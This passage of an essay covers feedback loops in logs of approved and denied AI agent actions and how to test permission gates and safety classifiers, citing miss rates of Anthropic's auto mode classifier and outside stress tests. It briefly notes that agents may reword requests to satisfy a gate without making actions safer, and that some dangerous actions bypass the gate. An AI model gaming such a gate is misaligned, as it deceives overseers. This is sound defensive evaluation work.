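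If the invented company's agents stopped proposing types B and C, the company would earn 6,981 units instead of 7,125, and the log would not show the work that agents no longer attempted. The overall approval rate would rise from 87% to 97.5%, and the harm rate among approved actions would fall from 0.86% to 0.5%, so a manager looking at those two figures would think the agents had improved.

Database engineers have a similar problem. The University of Pennsylvania's *Our group won the 2026 CIDR Best Paper Award* describes a paper by Ryan Marcus and others on logs of companies' database queries. Users learn to write queries that their database handles well, and engineers then tune the database for the queries in the log. Queries that users want but can't run never appear in the log, so nobody improves the database to handle them.

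Trial approvals can't fix this, because there are no requests to approve. The company can instead give the agent test tasks that require the missing action, or let an older version of the agent handle a small share of the work and compare what the two versions propose.

### Scores that improve while the data get worse

Ordinary performance measures may not reveal the loop. In one of the simulations in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, the model had an AUC of 0.799 on the applicants it had approved, but only 0.679 on an unbiased sample.

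Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, tracked such measures over repeated rounds of lending. They used three datasets from Taiwan, China and the United States with known repayment outcomes. A simulated bank started with a random sample of customers, then accepted new applicants only if its latest model predicted they would repay. They compared this bank's models with models trained on everyone.

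Accuracy usually fell slightly at the biased bank, while recall, the share of good borrowers that the model correctly identifies, rose significantly. Precision, the share of accepted applicants who repay, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Scarone and Baeza-Yates warn that an outside observer would conclude that the system was improving.

Recall can rise even if the model doesn't change, as invented figures show. Suppose a lender starts with complete data on 1,000 applicants, and a second 1,000 are exactly like them:

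| Data | Good, accepted | Bad, accepted | Good, refused | Bad, refused | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000, complete | 400 | 150 | 100 | 350 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Both groups, as the lender records them | 800 | 300 | 100 | 350 | 74.2% | 88.9% |
| Both groups, complete | 800 | 300 | 200 | 700 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The model makes the same mistakes in both groups. Recall seems to rise by nine percentage points only because the lender's data leave out the 100 good borrowers who were refused in the second group.

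Reject inference can mislead in a different way. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that reject inference methods can raise accuracy while recall collapses in a retraining cycle. The invented log shows how the two measures can diverge, with recall now meaning the share of harmful requests that a gate blocks. A gate that approves all 10,000 requests is 96.9% accurate, because only 309 are harmful, but its recall is zero. A gate that approves type A and denies the rest is only 82.2% accurate, but it blocks 86% of the harmful requests and earns twice as much.

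Outcomes filled in for denied actions can also carry old mistakes into a new model. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system for blocking fraudulent payments that learns partly from transactions an older system blocked, using newer models' risk scores as evidence about them. Over four months, its precision, weighted by the money involved, averaged 6.83 percentage points above that of the model already in use. But the paper warns that the method can pass on the old system's bias if the original blocks depended on features that the newer models don't use. The same problem arises when human reviewers deny actions because of information the new model doesn't have.

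Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) test trial approvals as a remedy. In their experiments, approving 2–5% of the applicants the lender would have rejected was enough to show how serious the feedback loop was, with almost no loss. Accuracy was higher without these approvals, but the lender's rejections were better with them. The results held for two learning methods and three real datasets.

The invented company would lose more from such trials. If the second gate approved 5% of type B requests at random, the expected loss would be 152 units a period. The company would benefit once demonstrations moved to their own database. The trials would then cause only one or two harms per period and give the company evidence of the 870 units it was missing.

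### Tests built from past denials

Testing each new gate on known dangerous actions may not break the loop if those actions come from past denials and incident reports, because the test will leave out the kinds of dangerous actions that reviewers and incident reporters missed.

Anthropic's March 2026 test of its auto mode classifier is an example. The 52 dangerous actions came from real sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them, which corresponds to about 9 of 52. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 9% to 30%. (It is approximate, because the 6.6% miss rate that Anthropic gives for the classifier's first stage isn't a whole number of actions out of 52. The figures may be averages over several runs.)

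The interval covers only chance variation among dangerous actions that someone caught. Let s be the share of all dangerous actions that people catch, and m the classifier's miss rate on the rest. Its overall miss rate is

s × 17% + (1 − s) × m

If people catch half of the dangerous actions, the overall rate could be anywhere from 8.5% to 58.5%, depending on m, the rate among the actions they miss. Collecting more caught actions would make the 17% estimate more precise but provide no information about m.

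Anthropic's later study with 1,053 testers lets us measure this effect, because every planted command was known to be dangerous. The classifier missed 6 of the 143 commands that testers denied (4.2%) and 110 of the 910 that they approved (12.1%). A test set built only from the testers' denials would therefore have shown a miss rate of 4.2%, while the rate for all the commands was 11.0%. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance if the commands were independent, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used, and a few hard ones could account for much of the gap. Still, the result suggests that people and classifiers tend to overlook some of the same dangers.

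The 11% isn't evidence that the classifier has improved since March, because the commands were different. The same is true of a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo withheld one set of attacks from Anthropic throughout. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

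An outside stress test of the early version, by Ji and colleagues, produced a much worse figure. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the test found a miss rate as high as 81%, and that 36.8% of the actions were outside the classifier's scope. A test limited to actions that reach the classifier would exclude the actions outside its scope. Developers should therefore report where a test's dangerous actions came from along with the miss rate, and test the whole system, including any actions that skip the gate.

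### Warning signs in the log

For each type of request, the company can track a few figures from one period to the next:

| Figure | Possible warning |
|---|---|
| Number of requests | A sharp fall may mean the agent has stopped proposing the action |
| Approval rate | A rate stuck at 0% prevents new outcomes, while one that jumps to 100% may mean the gate has dropped a distinction that reviewers made |
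| Time since the last observed outcome | Retraining has no new evidence if this keeps growing |
| Share of harmless outcomes that someone checked | A low share means that the recorded harm rate may be too low |

The overall approval rate is a poor substitute. In the two-round example, if the second gate approved all installs, the overall rate would fall only from the reviewers' 87% to about 80%, even though the approval rate for type B had fallen from 60% to zero.

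These figures can also change for harmless reasons, such as a new denial message. *MetaPermit* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, reports a test on 70 simulated attack cases chosen because they led to denials. When the system blocked calls silently, 76.7% of the cases with a denial had at least two denials. When it explained which condition had failed, 56.3% did. The company should therefore record the date of every change to the agent, the gate or its messages next to its own figures.

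### Planted requests and second reviews

Planted requests test for blind spots directly, because the company knows which ones are dangerous. They should look realistic but be unable to run, and their writers should draw on outside incident reports and their own ideas as well as past denials. If a gate blocks all 59 planted requests of one kind, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of requests like them. The company learns little about dangers the writers didn't think of, which is a good reason to have outsiders write some of the requests.

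The set also needs harmless requests, because without them a gate that denied everything would pass. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the display that most reduced approval of unsafe actions may also have made people more reluctant to approve safe ones. Participants approved 85.8% of the safe actions with that display and 91.7% with a conventional prompt.

Expert review of a random sample of denials, suggested earlier for estimating harm rates, can also find mistaken denials. A good second reviewer would probably approve nearly all of the 200 denied installs, which would give the company reason to reconsider how its reviewers handle them. Where it is safe, the company should check some of the second reviewers' opinions with trial approvals or reruns.

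Approved actions also need second reviews, to find harm that nobody reported. In the earlier example where the company noticed only a quarter of the type B harms, 162 of the 1,446 actions recorded as harmless had done harm. A careful inspection of 50 of those 1,446 actions would find five or six harmful ones on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1%.

### Giving denied requests another chance

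*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* simulated two ways to bring censored groups back into the data. One was to approve 1% of denied applicants, chosen either at random or with higher odds for those the model rated worst. The other was recourse, telling denied applicants what they could change to get approved. All versions led to some approvals for the censored group. In one setting, recourse raised the group's approval rate from zero to 41.6%, and recourse combined with random approvals raised it to 53.0%, close to the 58.6% with complete outcomes.

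Both methods had an advantage in these simulations because the researchers had removed the group's good borrowers from the starting data, which made the model wrong about the group. Favouring the worst-rated applicants worked well for the same reason. In an approval log, the worst-rated requests may really be the most dangerous, so favouring them could be harmful.

Random approvals are also slow to produce outcomes for rare kinds of request. Suppose a safe kind of request makes up 1% of the company's 1,300 denials per period, or 13 requests. With a trial probability of 1%, the company would wait nearly eight periods on average to see one outcome. It would do better to set a higher trial probability for kinds of request that second reviewers consider safe.

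For an agent, recourse is a denial message that explains what would make the action acceptable. In the *MetaPermit* test, agents completed the user's task after a denial in 50.0% of cases when the message explained the failed condition, compared with 32.5% when it said only that the call was denied. But the original action remains untested, as with any edited request. The paper on censoring also warns that applicants may change features that affect the prediction without affecting repayment. An agent might similarly reword a request to satisfy the gate without making the action any safer.

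### A fixed, randomly sampled test set

To compare successive gates, the company needs a test set that none of them influenced. The company should choose the requests at random before anyone approves or denies them, and keep them out of all training. For each denied request, it then needs an outcome from a trial approval, a rerun or an expert's judgement, and should record which it used. The experts may have the same blind spots as the reviewers, so the company should also report each gate's score with the expert-judged requests left out.

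Dangerous actions are rare, which helps explain why developers build tests from known cases. At the invented log's overall harm rate of 3.09%, a random sample would need about 1,700 requests to include 52 harmful ones, while a sample of only type B would need about 360. The company can therefore sample the riskier types more heavily and weight the results by each type's true share, as long as it samples at random within each type.

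A fixed test set also becomes less trustworthy with repeated use. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies systems that use the same test set to choose one update after another. It checks each accepted update on 50,000 separate examples that no method can use, and counts the update as false if it brings no improvement on them. For example, if ten gates each truly catch 80% of dangerous requests and the company tests them all on the same 200, the best score will be about 84% on average by luck, assuming the gates' errors are independent.

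The company can keep one set for choosing between gates and a second for infrequent final checks. It should also add a fresh random sample every few months, because an old set contains only the kinds of action that agents were proposing when the company collected it. Scores on the old set still show whether a new gate has lost an ability an earlier gate had.
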